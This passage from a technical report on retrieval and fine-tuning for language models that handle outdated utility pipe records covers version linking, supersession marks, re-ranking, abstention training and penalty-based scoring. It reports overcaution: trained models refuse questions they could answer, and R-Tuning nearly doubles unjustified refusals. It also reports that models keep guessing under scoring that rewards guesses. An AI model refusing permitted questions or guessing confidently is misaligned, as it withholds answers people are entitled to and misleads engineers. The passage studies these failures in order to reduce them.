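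Some designs ask the model to estimate how quickly a record will go out of date. In *Caching for the Future* (2026), a language model assigns each item in an agent's memory a perishability score and a time horizon. If the model is unavailable, a keyword rule gives ordinary facts a horizon of 45 days. Such guesses may be adequate for notes about meetings, but a rule that expired every pipe card after 45 days would only produce false flags.

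### When the building and its model disagree

New evidence from the site can distinguish between records of the same kind, which rates can't do. *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared measured roadworks in Berlin with the city's official map. The map listed all but two, but no entry matched the measured location. On one street, the detection system found roadworks in November 2024 that the map did not include until late April 2025.

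A disagreement doesn't show which source is wrong. In the robot's case, the BIM may have a wall in the wrong place, a whole room may have shifted, or the robot may have misjudged its own position. Zhang and colleagues decide between these explanations by counting "witnesses", meaning references that independently fix a position along the direction of the error. With one witness, the robot adjusts its position estimate and sees no conflict. With two, it detects a conflict but can't tell which witness is wrong. A third can show which is wrong by agreeing with one of them.

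Scanning the same walls again doesn't add independent evidence. If a whole room may have shifted, its walls together count as only one piece of evidence, just as three copies of a pipe card do. To check whether the room has shifted, the robot may have to look through the door at a wall outside.

The method names a cause only when the evidence rules out every other candidate. Otherwise it keeps the candidates, leaves the BIM unchanged and relies on the robot's motion tracking in the disputed direction. Even when it identifies a wall or room as the cause, it only proposes a correction for a person to check.

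In 7,200 simulated cases where the robot could detect a fault but not identify it, the method named a cause 120 times and was wrong once. A comparison method, which abstained when its own uncertainty was high, answered equally often and was wrong 38 times. The new method also answered reliably when it had enough evidence, naming the right cause in 5,574 of 5,600 such cases and never a wrong one. The comparison is slightly unfair because the other method, which the researchers had reconstructed from a published paper, could not identify the robot's position as the cause. But the difference was almost the same for wall faults alone.

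Tests in real buildings also showed the drawback of this caution. On one university floor, no single explanation fitted the scan in 18% to 23% of the outputs, so the robot had to report its position as unavailable. The method assumes one fault at a time, while a real building may have several. Another reconstructed method, which relied on the BIM, kept reporting a position on one stretch of that floor. It typically reported an uncertainty of about half a millimetre along each axis, although its position was about 40 cm off. An overconfident setting in the reconstruction probably made this worse, but any uncertainty estimate that assumes the record is right will leave out errors in the record.

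The method also labels cases where the evidence agrees with the record only because nobody has properly tested the record. When the researchers shifted a corridor lengthwise in the BIM, the robot's estimated position shifted with it, so the two still matched. In 84 of 97 such outputs, the method marked that direction "unverified". A pipe register could likewise distinguish entries that a crew has confirmed from those that nobody has contradicted.

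### Reading evidence from photographs

Photographs are the cheapest new evidence from a site, but they show what is there better than where it is. In *Agent2BIM* (Wang and García de Soto, 2026), an AI agent built digital models of a laboratory from different kinds of images and scans. Using five panoramic photographs and the width of one door, the agent recognised 100 of 103 components but placed only 9 within 20 cm of their true positions. With a short laser scan from a smartphone, it placed 89 within that distance.

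Giving the agent an older building model improved its results for pipes and ducts, but could also carry the older model's errors into the new one. The new model is therefore not an independent check on the old one.

*RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 1,378 computer-generated images of solar installation and vehicle repair. The models were good at reading text, with average scores of at least 90% on eight of ten kinds of text, although the average fell to 59% for 17-character vehicle identification numbers. They were much worse at measurement. On average, they read a tape measure to within an eighth of an inch only 11% of the time, and the best models managed 36%. When asked whether a particular bolt was present, they were right 67% of the time.

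The models also judged 75% of upright tape measures to be leaning. Even if they had caught every leaning tape, a report of a lean would have had a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.75, or 1.33. A sign that weak would raise the probability that a card is wrong from 25% to only 31%.

The models that did best on the generated images also tended to do best on real photographs, in the three tasks where the researchers could compare the two. None of the benchmark's tasks involved comparing a photograph with an old record. Its results suggest that a close-up of the maker's printed marking on a pipe is likely to be more useful than a wide shot from which the model has to judge a distance, and that a person should read the tape measure and write down the number.

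## Removing or marking superseded documents before the model reads them

Some later documents show that an earlier record is out of date. If a completed work order shows that a crew replaced the pipe at 14 Mill Street in 1987, the utility can link the order to the 1948 card once, instead of relying on the model to connect them every time somebody asks. Linking them requires no model training, and large models already respond well to prompts that state when an old rule stopped applying.

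### Linking the versions

A linked record needs only a few extra fields. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), which describes a store of facts for AI agents, gives each fact a start date, an end date and a pointer to its replacement. An ordinary search returns only the facts that are currently valid. The Mill Street records might look like this:

| Field | Card | Work order |
|---|---|---|
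| Asset | Service line, 14 Mill Street | Service line, 14 Mill Street |
| Material | Copper | Plastic |
| Valid from | 1948 | 1987 |
| Valid to | 1987 | Not known |
| Superseded by | Work order of 1987 | None found |

A pointer to the document that ended a record's validity matters as much as the validity dates. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), on retrieval in law, notes that a validity interval alone does not capture the act that ended a rule. Similarly, an engineer who can open the work order behind a changed record can check whether the crew finished the job.

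Software also needs a default for missing dates. *post-graph-rag* (2026), a retrieval system, treats a fact with no stated period as always valid. That may suit a novel, but in a pipe register it would mean treating every undated card as permanently correct, so "not known" is a safer default. The system also discards vague dates, on the principle that a wrong date is worse than none. A utility could keep more information by storing a range, such as "replaced between 1980 and 1995".

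Whoever files a superseding document should link it to the one it replaces, because a search may never return both. According to *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), a superseding document often uses different vocabulary from the one it replaces. A question about whether a drug's approval still holds retrieves the approval but not the recall notice. Similarly, a question about the service line at 14 Mill Street may match the card much better than a work order titled "Mains renewal, phase 2". If the two are linked, the software can fetch the newer document whenever it finds the older one.

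In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) measured how much such links help, using 869 questions about software documentation with many versions. Linking the versions and searching only the one the question concerned raised accuracy by 21 to 47 percentage points over ordinary search. On amended British laws, the full system answered about three in four questions correctly, compared with one in four for ordinary search.

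A plain filter on document name and version number can achieve most of this gain. With one model, the filter scored 85.5%, compared with 86.1% for a graph database linking the versions. The graph was more useful for changes that no document mentions. For example, if revision B of a floor plan shows a partition and revision C doesn't, neither drawing records the removal. Stuhlmann and colleagues compared consecutive versions in advance and stored each difference as a separate fact, which raised the same model's accuracy on such questions from 59% to 86%.

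Gaps in the sequence made these answers less precise but not less reliable. When the researchers kept only 26% of the versions, the system identified the exact version in which a change occurred 20% of the time, but it picked the right pair of surviving versions 85% of the time. They also warn that version order is not date order, since publishers may update an old version after releasing a newer one. Similarly, if an office rescans revision B after issuing revision C, the older revision has the later file date, so the revision letter should take priority over the file date.

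### Overwriting or keeping a marked history

Overwriting an old entry is the simplest way to stop a model from reading it, but in engineering records this can destroy evidence that somebody needs later. If a utility replaces the lead in the public part of a water line and overwrites "lead" with "copper", the register no longer shows that a galvanized pipe on the customer's side was once downstream of lead and must be replaced. Legal records also need their history because, as *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) explains, the right answer may depend on whether a provision was valid on a particular date.

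Old statements can be kept without making the answers worse. *StaleBench* compared overwriting old statements with marking them invalid, using 468 public facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. When the software reliably recognised two statements as versions of one fact, both methods put the current version first 97.2% of the time. Marking took about twice the storage (995 entries compared with 467), which is trivial for text, and it lets someone undo the change if the software wrongly treated two statements as versions of one fact.

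Some links between cards and later documents will be mistaken. With the invented figures used earlier, software that retired every card with a later renewal contract would retire 100 wrong entries and 75 correct ones per 1,000 cards. A contract for the whole street should therefore give a card the status "questioned", which leaves it visible next to the contract. The status "superseded" requires stronger evidence, such as a completed work order for that house.

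Letting a language model delete entries is riskier still. *StaleBench* also tested a method in which a model reviews the five stored facts most similar to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. Qwen2.5 14B deleted facts about people the new statement did not mention, and search then returned no version of 13% of the facts. With the larger GLM-4.6, the figure was about 1%.

Marks help only if the search uses them. Graphiti, an open-source memory system, correctly marked most superseded facts in the same tests, but its default search did not use the marks. That search ranked the current version first for 35% of questions, compared with 46% for a plain search over the same statements. Ranking facts still marked valid above the others raised this to 83%. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) recommends checking whether a record is still current when a system reads it, which would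 catch this kind of failure.

It is probably better to mention an old value in the current record, as in "plastic since 1987, previously copper", than to display each version as a separate dated entry. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), another study of agent memory, a model answered 79 of 81 questions about past values correctly when the current record mentioned the old value in a sentence, and 72 when the system displayed the versions as separate dated entries.

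### Why a better ranking can produce worse answers

Many systems keep every version and try to rank the newest first. In *StaleBench*, which drew on 892 changing facts and reserved some for tuning, an ordinary search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of questions. The versions differed only in the detail that had changed, so the search had no good basis for ranking the current one higher. Taking the two best matches and putting the newer one first raised the share of questions with a current top result from 46.4% to 92.5%.

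But in 97.4% of cases, the five results passed to the model still contained both a current and an outdated version. The table shows how often two models then gave the current answer, with and without the year beside each statement.

| What the search did | Qwen2.5 14B, no years | GLM-4.6, no years | Qwen2.5 14B, years shown | GLM-4.6, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by similarity | 56% | 61% | 96% | 96% |
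| Put the newer of the top two first | 33% | 68% | 96% | 94% |
| Matched names, kept old versions | 33% | 68% | 98% | 96% |
| Matched names, removed old versions | 98% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison. Both methods returned the same top result for all 468 questions, so a developer who checked only that result would have rated them equal. They differed only in the other four results, yet without years the gap in accuracy was 65.6 points for Qwen and 29.5 points for GLM.

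Qwen's odd decline in the second row comes mostly from the order of the statements. When it read the current statement and then one outdated statement, it was right 31% of the time, compared with 85% when the current statement came last. Re-ranking moved the current statement to the top, the worst place for this model. Newer models would probably lose less accuracy.

Showing the year closed almost the whole gap, so a utility with trustworthy dates may not need to remove anything. But that result depends on an unusually tidy test in which every statement had a correct year and the newest one was always true.

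### Matching two names for one pipe

All of these methods depend on recognising when documents describe the same thing, which is the hardest step. One document may identify a property as "14 Mill Street", another as "lot 22" and a third by a customer account number. If the software doesn't connect them, it will still treat the old card as current, however accurate the dates are.

*StaleBench* measured the cost by replacing full names with short forms in the later statements, so that "Marcelo Ebrard" became "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard". These are the shares of questions for which the current version came first:

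| How the software matched names | Full names | Short forms |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 97% | 17% |
| Similarity of the whole statement | 86% | 51% |
| A language model's judgement | 85% | 46% |
| Similar spelling, using a list of full names | 97% | 71% |
| A list of full names and their short forms | 97% | 78% |
| The same list, applied to the question too | 99% | 91% |

The language model usually saw the right candidate but often declined to link it. The comparison is not quite fair, because the model had no list of names. Still, a list of known names seems more worthwhile than a larger model, and applying it to the question takes almost no extra work. The list has to be fairly complete. Matching by spelling also can't connect a nickname such as "VR46" with the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi, and it wouldn't connect "lot 22" with "14 Mill Street" either. A utility can avoid much of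 the problem by giving each pipe a permanent number and writing it on every new document, but somebody still has to match the old documents to the pipes.

Linking too many records is also a mistake. In *Ground Truth First*, a system filed a permanent allergy under a person's current state of health, so a later record of a passing cold superseded it. The same error can occur in pipe records if the register has one entry for the whole service line. A work order for plastic in the public part would then supersede a valid record of lead in the private part. The register needs a separate, dated entry for each part.

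### Letting the newest document win

If nobody has linked the versions, software can still use dates to choose between the documents that a search returns. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with one current and two outdated documents for each question. Their re-ranker took the four best matches and gave each a score of

$s = 0.5 \times \text{similarity} + 0.5 \times \text{recency} + 0.1 \times \text{supersession}$

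Recency ranges from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The last term is 1 if the document contains explicit language about replacing another document.

With correct dates, this lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. Poisoning rates still remained between 53% and 61%. The formula may be part of the reason, because in a collection spanning 40 years, a document five years newer gains only about 0.06, which a small difference in similarity can cancel.

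Without dates, three of the four rates fell by 1 to 4 points and one rose by 1.1, but none of these changes was significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any field, so it did worse than a search that ignored dates.

*Re3* (Cao, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compares individual facts instead of whole documents. The system first runs a search that considers the dates in the question and the documents. A small language model then extracts facts from the results and groups those about the same property of the same thing. The system treats the most recently published value in each group as current and removes documents that support an older one.

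On questions about weather forecasts, where several forecasts for one day may disagree, Re3 was right 87% of the time, compared with 70% for the best alternative. (The paper's headline gain of 25.2% is the relative increase, equal to 17.6 points.) Cao and colleagues' own breakdown suggests that most of the gain came from finding forecasts for the right day, though they credit the filter for outdated facts. The basic system scored 50%, adding only the filter gave 54%, and adding only the date-aware search gave 85%. On the benchmark of changed Wikipedia facts, whose questions contain no dates, the filter alone raised accuracy from 59% to 63%.

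Re3 assumes that every document has a publication date and that the latest value is true. The second assumption fails for copied records. If the register entry typed from the 1948 card were dated 1995, the filter would remove the 1987 work order. That is worse than a bad ranking, because the model would have no conflict to flag. The filter should instead use the date when somebody last observed the pipe.

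Replacing entries in the order they arrive doesn't avoid the problem. When *StaleBench* delivered the older report last for a quarter of the facts, overwriting put the current version first only 73% of the time, down from 97%. A utility would create the same situation by scanning old cards after digitizing its recent work orders. Overwriting only when the new entry had a later date brought the figure back to 97%, but that again requires correct dates.

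### When no newer document exists

Every method so far needs a second document. *StaleBench* also tested the two models with only an outdated statement, and neither answered any of the 468 questions correctly. With no document, GLM-4.6 had answered 24% correctly. Adding the year to the outdated statement produced one correct answer from Qwen and none from GLM.

If the crew at 14 Mill Street left no paperwork in 1987, the software passes the card on as valid. Labeling the card "current" would make this worse, because it would suggest that somebody had checked. An accurate label would be "No later record found, pipe not inspected."

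In the earlier figures, 250 of every 1,000 cards are wrong. Of these, 100 are for streets with a renewal contract, which could be a reason to doubt the card. The other 150 have no contract, so they would reach the model unmarked and look the same as the 675 correct cards without one.

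## Building training examples and fine-tuning on them

Even with a clean document store, the model has to decide what to tell the engineer about each card. Fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on examples of good replies, could improve that decision. But if a developer collects 1,000 outdated cards and writes a warning for each, the model may learn to attach a warning to every card.

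### Pairs that differ in one detail

Contrasting pairs make that shortcut less likely. The two examples in a pair differ only in one detail that changes the correct reply, so a model has to use that detail to get both right.

A developer can build a pair of training examples from one document by asking the same question with a date before the document became outdated and a date after. In the stale-document study, Ahmed and colleagues gave current and outdated documents the same format, so that they differed only in what they recommended and whether it still applied. The training input should also contain some evidence of the change. Otherwise the model can only memorize that change or guess from the dates, and neither will help much with other documents.

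Another kind of pair consists of a complete document and a copy with a needed passage removed. The copy is included because a model trained only on complete evidence never sees an example in which it should abstain. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) uses such pairs for questions that require a chain of facts. Its training method compares the model's tendency to answer with its tendency to abstain at neighbouring levels of evidence, such as with and without the last fact in the chain.

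For the pipe at 14 Mill Street, a pair could look like this:

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the service line at 14 Mill Street made of? | What is the service line at 14 Mill Street made of? |
| Card | 1948, "copper" | 1948, "copper" |
| Other document | A 1987 contract to renew service pipes on Mill Street | A 1987 contract to renew service pipes on Bridge Street |
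| Target reply | The card of 1948 lists copper, but the utility signed a contract in 1987 to renew service pipes on this street, so the entry may no longer hold. Check the pipe at the meter. | The card of 1948 lists copper. The search found no later work on Mill Street and no inspection of this pipe. |

The second example includes the Bridge Street contract as well as the card because, with the card alone, the model could learn to warn whenever it sees two documents or the year 1987.

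Pairs can also come from field checks, with one card that a crew later confirmed and one that a crew refuted. These need more care, because the documents for the two houses may be identical. Suppose the training set contains 100 cards that look the same, of which 25 proved wrong. The developer writes a warning as the target for those 25 and a plain answer for the other 75. If the model warns with probability $q$, its average loss on that choice is

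$-0.25 \log q - 0.75 \log(1-q)$,

which is lowest at $q = 0.25$. The trained model would then warn about a random quarter of such cards, or about none of them if the software always picks the most likely reply.

All 100 cards should therefore have the same target, such as "copper, according to a 1948 card, but about a quarter of similar cards have proved wrong." The rate comes from the excavations, and the targets should differ only where the documents differ. The developer also has to remove any paperwork the excavation produced. If the file for a refuted card contains the crew's repair order, the model will learn to rely on a document that doesn't exist for pipes nobody has dug up.

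### What a label costs

Each target needs a source of truth, and the four main candidates differ greatly in cost.

| Source | Cost per label | What it establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excavation | High, because a crew has to expose each pipe | What is in the ground on that day | Crews rarely choose sites at random |
| Laser scan | Moderate, because one visit covers many surfaces | Where the visible surfaces are | It misses everything behind them |
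| Dated public facts | Low, because software can compare versions of a page | When a published statement changed | The model may already know the answer |
| Software documentation | Very low once the tests exist | Whether an instruction works in a given version | A test can fail for unrelated reasons |

Software documentation is the easiest source of training examples because a computer can check it. A developer can run the same documented command on successive versions of a program and record the version in which it stops working. This produces a before-and-after pair of examples without anyone having to visit a site in person.

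*Never the Number* (2026) describes another cheap source of training examples, a system that translates questions into database queries by fixed rules. The paper reports that normal use of the system produced tens of thousands of question-and-query pairs at no labelling cost. Fine-tuning a model on them took a few hours on one multi-GPU machine, compared with the year spent building the system. The paper calls these labels correct by construction, but that applies only to the queries, not to the records they retrieve.

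A sensible compromise is probably to use cheap labels to teach general skills, such as comparing dates and naming a missing document, and to save excavations for learning how often particular kinds of card are wrong. Nobody appears to have tested this approach on utility records.

### Shortcuts and test sites

A model learns whatever pattern predicts the targets, including ones the developer never intended. The most obvious unintended pattern here is "old means wrong". If every outdated card in the training set is from the 1940s and every sound one is from the 1990s, the model can get every example right by reading only the date. To prevent this, the training set needs old cards that crews have confirmed and recent ones that they have refuted.

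Wording can also reveal whether a question is answerable. To avoid this, Thakur and colleagues used the same procedure to write answerable and unanswerable Minecraft questions, and chose, from three candidate models, the one whose two kinds of question were hardest to tell apart by wording. They also dropped questions containing a month, a year, or words such as "new" or "recently", because these would reveal that the subject was a recent addition. A developer who removes passages from pipe records should likewise check that the cuts don't leave half a sentence or an unusually short page.

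The documents included with training examples can teach a model another shortcut. *Contrast Matters* (2026) studied translation models that see a few worked examples before each new sentence. A model trained only with examples similar to the new sentence sometimes copied one of their translations word for word. Mixing unrelated, fairly similar and nearly identical examples in training reduced the problem, and leaving out one of the more similar kinds hurt performance on test sentences of that kind. Similarly, a pipe assistant trained only on searches that found the right card could copy the entry for No. 12 when the card for No. 14 is missing. Its training set should include searches that return the right card, a neighbour's card or nothing useful.

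Test sites must stay out of training altogether, and splitting the cards at random isn't enough. If No. 14 Mill Street is in the training set and No. 16 is in the test set, training already includes the 1987 contract for the street. The model could get No. 16 right by memorizing that Mill Street needs a warning, which wouldn't help in parts of town outside the training set. The developer should keep whole streets out of training, along with any contract that covers them and any copies of their cards. A stricter test would use another utility's records.

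### From R-Tuning to K2-Horizon

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model an input with its target reply and adjusts the model's weights to make that reply more probable. The usual loss is

$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, d)$,

where $x$ is the question, $d$ the documents and $y_t$ the tokens of the target reply. The sum covers only the reply, so the training doesn't reward the model for reproducing the card.

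Training can be fairly cheap, and a utility would probably spend far more on digging than on computing. The evidence-sufficiency study used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + (\alpha/k)BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices of rank $k$. At the study's rank of 16, correcting a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix means training 64,000 new numbers instead of 4 million. The whole run took 400 updates of a model with 3 billion parameters.

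Early work on such targets focused on what a model knows from memory. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023) argued that ordinary instruction tuning trains models to complete an answer whether or not they know it. Their method finds the questions a model gets wrong, then trains it to admit that it doesn't know the answers. They reported that the trained models became better both at answering questions they knew and at declining the rest.

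R-Tuning chooses its targets by testing the model, whereas a more recent recipe looks at the question. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models, describes how the developers built their abstention data:

1. They collected passages from public sources and recorded where each came from and when they had copied it.
2. A language model wrote six questions and answers from each passage. Filters rejected questions that gave away the answer or mentioned "the passage", and a further check confirmed that the passage supported the answer.
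3. A language model then reviewed each question with its source. If the answer depended on a particular source, such as the calories in one product, or on an unstated date, such as a current policy, it replaced the answer with "I don't know". General facts and clearly dated historical facts kept their answers.
4. The developers generated four replies to each question, with the option of abstaining. They kept the fully correct replies and the abstentions, and discarded the rest.

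If two of the four replies are right, one abstains and one is wrong, the two right replies and the abstention go into the training set. The model is therefore trained both to answer and to abstain on the same question. This seems reasonable for borderline cases, but it may teach the model to decline some questions it could have answered.

The models answer these questions from memory, so the recipe only partly applies to pipes. "What is the service line at 14 Mill Street made of?" depends on one particular record, so the review would change the answer to "I don't know". That is correct when the model has no documents. But if the model can see the card, that answer would withhold an entry that is probably right without telling the engineer why it is in doubt. A utility could still use the review step to find questions that depend on an unstated date, then write a flag as the target instead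 of "I don't know".

The largest K2-Horizon model became much less likely to invent answers. On a test of factual recall, its score for avoiding wrong answers rose from 15 to 35 after the developers used reward-based training and merged several specialist models, then to 75 after a final round of supervised fine-tuning. Its accuracy stayed between 23% and 25%, so it had learned to decline to answer more often, not to recall more facts. The developers changed many other things during these stages, so the scores don't show how much the abstention data contributed.

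The share of abstention examples also matters. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) raised this share from 10% to 50% while teaching new facts to Llama-3.1-8B. Abstention increased by nearly 53%, and accuracy on general questions fell by 6.2%. That is a fairly good trade-off, but other models have lost far more accuracy.

### Refusing questions the model could answer

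The clearest evidence of this drawback comes from *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. Zhou, Huang and colleagues first identified the questions each model could reliably answer without documents. They then added ten retrieved passages, either all irrelevant or with one that contained the answer.

Qwen2.5-7B refused none of the questions it could answer when given no documents, but refused 36% of them when given ten irrelevant passages. The researchers then fine-tuned the model in several ways, using the same training questions each time. The methods included R-Tuning and in-context fine-tuning, which adds retrieved passages to the training examples.

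| Training | Known questions refused, ten irrelevant passages | Overall score, ten irrelevant passages | Overall score, one relevant passage in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 29% | 86% |
| R-Tuning | 68% | 46% | 83% |
| Irrelevant passages; answer if known, otherwise refuse | 27% | 62% | 79% |
| Relevant passages; always answer | 0% | 40% | 83% |
| Mixture of both kinds of passage and target | 2% | 46% | 83% |

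The overall score counts correct answers and justified refusals. R-Tuning raised this score when every passage was irrelevant, because the model refused many more questions that it could not answer. But R-Tuning also nearly doubled unjustified refusals. Training with irrelevant passages gave a higher overall score and fewer unjustified refusals than R-Tuning.

Every kind of training lowered the score when one passage contained the answer. The model trained only on irrelevant passages refused 23% of the questions in that setting, presumably because it had learned that the passages were never useful. The true loss may be larger than the table shows, because Zhou and colleagues kept their original labels, which could still count a refusal as justified even though one of the passages now contained the answer.

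This is a greater concern on Mill Street than refusals of known questions. A model has no reliable memory of a particular pipe, so it should refuse if the search returns only the neighbours' cards. But it should not overlook the card for No. 14 when it is among the ten results. In the mixed training, relevant passages always came with an answer, and the resulting model refused only 6% of all questions when every passage was irrelevant. The developer therefore has to get the balance of targets right as well as add more kinds of example.

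The Minecraft tests suggest that this kind of training mainly changes how readily a model answers. Trust-Align 3B declined many questions that its base model answered correctly: the base model scored 43% on the answerable questions that Trust-Align declined. On the questions Trust-Align attempted, it was about as accurate as its base model (52% compared with 50%). The comparison is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align, because its developers trained it to use only the documents, while the test also accepted answers from memory.

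A different prompt sometimes achieves much of the effect of fine-tuning. Abstain-R1, another model trained to flag gaps, did so for 88% of the unanswerable questions when Thakur and colleagues used the prompt from its training. Its base model, without the extra training, did so for 76% with the same prompt and 36% with the standard one. A utility should therefore try better prompts before it pays for fine-tuning, and compare the fine-tuned model with the original model using the best prompt it has found.

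### How far the training carries over

Researchers disagree about whether abstention carries over to new subjects. Zhang and colleagues called refusal a "meta-skill" because their models also declined to answer questions in datasets outside the training domain. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that abstention training generalizes poorly across domains, along with a result from *AbstentionBench* that fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to abstain.

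Their own study traced abstention to individual training examples. They started with 300 unanswerable questions and suitable refusals, then estimated how each of 64,000 ordinary training examples affected the model's tendency to give those refusals. For a training example $z$, the estimate is

$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$.

Here $f$ measures how probable the refusals are, $\nabla L(z)$ describes how the example changes the model's weights, and $H$ accounts for the curvature of the training loss. If the value is positive, giving the example slightly more weight in training should make refusals more likely.

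The researchers selected 1,600 examples from either end of this ranking, or 2.5% of the training set. Deleting them or doubling their weight had no consistent effect. Replacing the answers in these examples with refusals worked much better. When the researchers rewrote the examples with the most negative scores, OLMo2-7B declined 63% of unanswerable questions, up from 47%, compared with 50% when they rewrote randomly chosen examples. The share of its refusals that were justified fell from 77% to 68%.

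The gains were mostly on questions with no known answer and questions based on a false assumption, the two types the researchers had used to select the examples. On questions that lacked necessary context, which are the closest match to a card with a blank material box, the selected examples often did worse than random ones. The replacement answers were also general statements of uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to name the document that casts doubt on a record.

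Luo and colleagues also tried the reverse, replacing the selected answers with statements of willingness to help, and the models abstained less. A utility that fine-tunes an assistant on its old help-desk replies could likewise make it abstain less if staff routinely answered "copper" without mentioning that nobody had checked.

### Training on construction records

No published study appears to have trained a language model on construction or utility records that crews had checked in the field. *CEQuest* (2025), a test of construction estimating, notes a lack of public datasets for evaluating language models on important construction tasks.

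The closest work uses different kinds of labels. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority* (2026) adapts a model to the vocabulary of Japanese bridge inspections. It also describes earlier work that trained models to recognize concrete defects in engineering records. A model can recognize a defect in a report without judging whether the report still matches the bridge. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (2025) deals with building codes, which specify how to build something but don't record what a particular crew did.

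Records like Flint's could fill part of this gap. Its comparison covers 6,777 lines with both a record category and a later field result, more than four times the number of examples that changed the models' behaviour in the study by Luo and colleagues. But a model trained only on Flint's cards could learn local conventions, such as the order of materials in "Copper/Lead". If clerks in another town wrote them in the opposite order, the model would assign the lead to the wrong end of the pipe.

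## Training with a cost for wrong answers

Supervised fine-tuning needs someone to write a good reply for every example, while reinforcement learning needs only a score. The model writes its own replies, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This suits records whose errors leave no trace. Fine-tuning on the outcomes of identical cards leads to random warnings. Training to maximise the average score doesn't encourage this randomness, because one reply to such cards scores best on average. However, the usual scoring is wrong for this purpose and has to be changed.

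### Why right-or-wrong marking teaches guessing

Most training and testing gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to an exam without negative marking and show that abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. If a model has a 30% chance of guessing a pipe's material correctly, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than one with the same knowledge that abstains when unsure.

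"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. Developers who tune their models to do well on these benchmarks therefore also encourage guessing. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess can still earn a point when the retrieved record is blank.

The argument about marking doesn't establish how strongly any particular model has learned to guess, but *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) provides some evidence. In that study, 11 leading models of the time were told that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and none for abstaining. They typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, so at the higher penalties they would have scored better by never answering. Newer models may respond better to such a warning, but a utility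 shouldn't assume that a line in the prompt is enough to stop the guessing.

### The break-even point

The remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

$p - \lambda(1-p)$,

which is above zero only when

$p > \dfrac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$.

A developer can also start from the confidence $t$ that an answer should require and set the penalty to $t/(1-t)$. For 75% confidence, that gives a penalty of 3. (Kalai and colleagues' paper prints 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.)

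Of the lines that Flint recorded as copper, 74.9% were copper throughout. With $\lambda = 1$, the break-even point is 50%, and answering "copper" scores 0.749 − 0.251, or about 0.50, on average. With $\lambda = 3$, the break-even point is 75%, and the same answer scores 0.749 − 0.753, or −0.004, so the model should abstain by a very small margin. The inspections put the true share at about 73% to 77%, so we can't tell from them whether it is above or below 75%.

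Abstaining would withhold an entry that is right three times out of four, so the scheme needs a third option, which is to give the entry with a flag. The scores might look like this, with invented values for the flagged answer:

| Reply | Card is right | Card is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Copper" | 1 | −3 |
| "Copper", with a flag | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

At 74.9%, the flagged answer earns 0.8 × 0.749 − 0.5 × 0.251, or 0.47, far more than either alternative. In general, if a false flag costs $k$ and a flagged wrong answer costs $m$, flagging is the best choice when

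$\dfrac{m}{1-k+m} < p < \dfrac{\lambda-m}{\lambda-m+k}$.

With the values in the table, the model should abstain below 38%, flag between 38% and 93%, and give a plain answer above 93%. The small deduction for an unnecessary flag is essential, because without it the upper limit would rise to 100% and the best policy would be to flag every card.

None of the experiments below scores flagged answers in this way. They reward abstaining, so they test whether models can learn to respond to a penalty, but not whether models would learn to use flagged answers well.

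### Scoring replies in groups

Most of these experiments use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. It works as follows:

1. The model writes several replies to the same question, often eight.
2. A program or a second model scores each reply.
3. The software subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the reply's advantage.
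4. Training makes the words of replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A limit on the size of each step, and usually a penalty for drifting from the original model, keep the changes small.
5. The process repeats with new questions and the updated model.

Suppose that two of eight replies are right, four are wrong and two abstain. The advantages depend heavily on the marking:

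| Reply | 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.73 | +1.51 |
| Abstains | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.90 |

When training marks answers only as right or wrong, it discourages abstaining as much as answering wrongly. Adding a penalty for wrong answers can make training slightly encourage abstaining instead.

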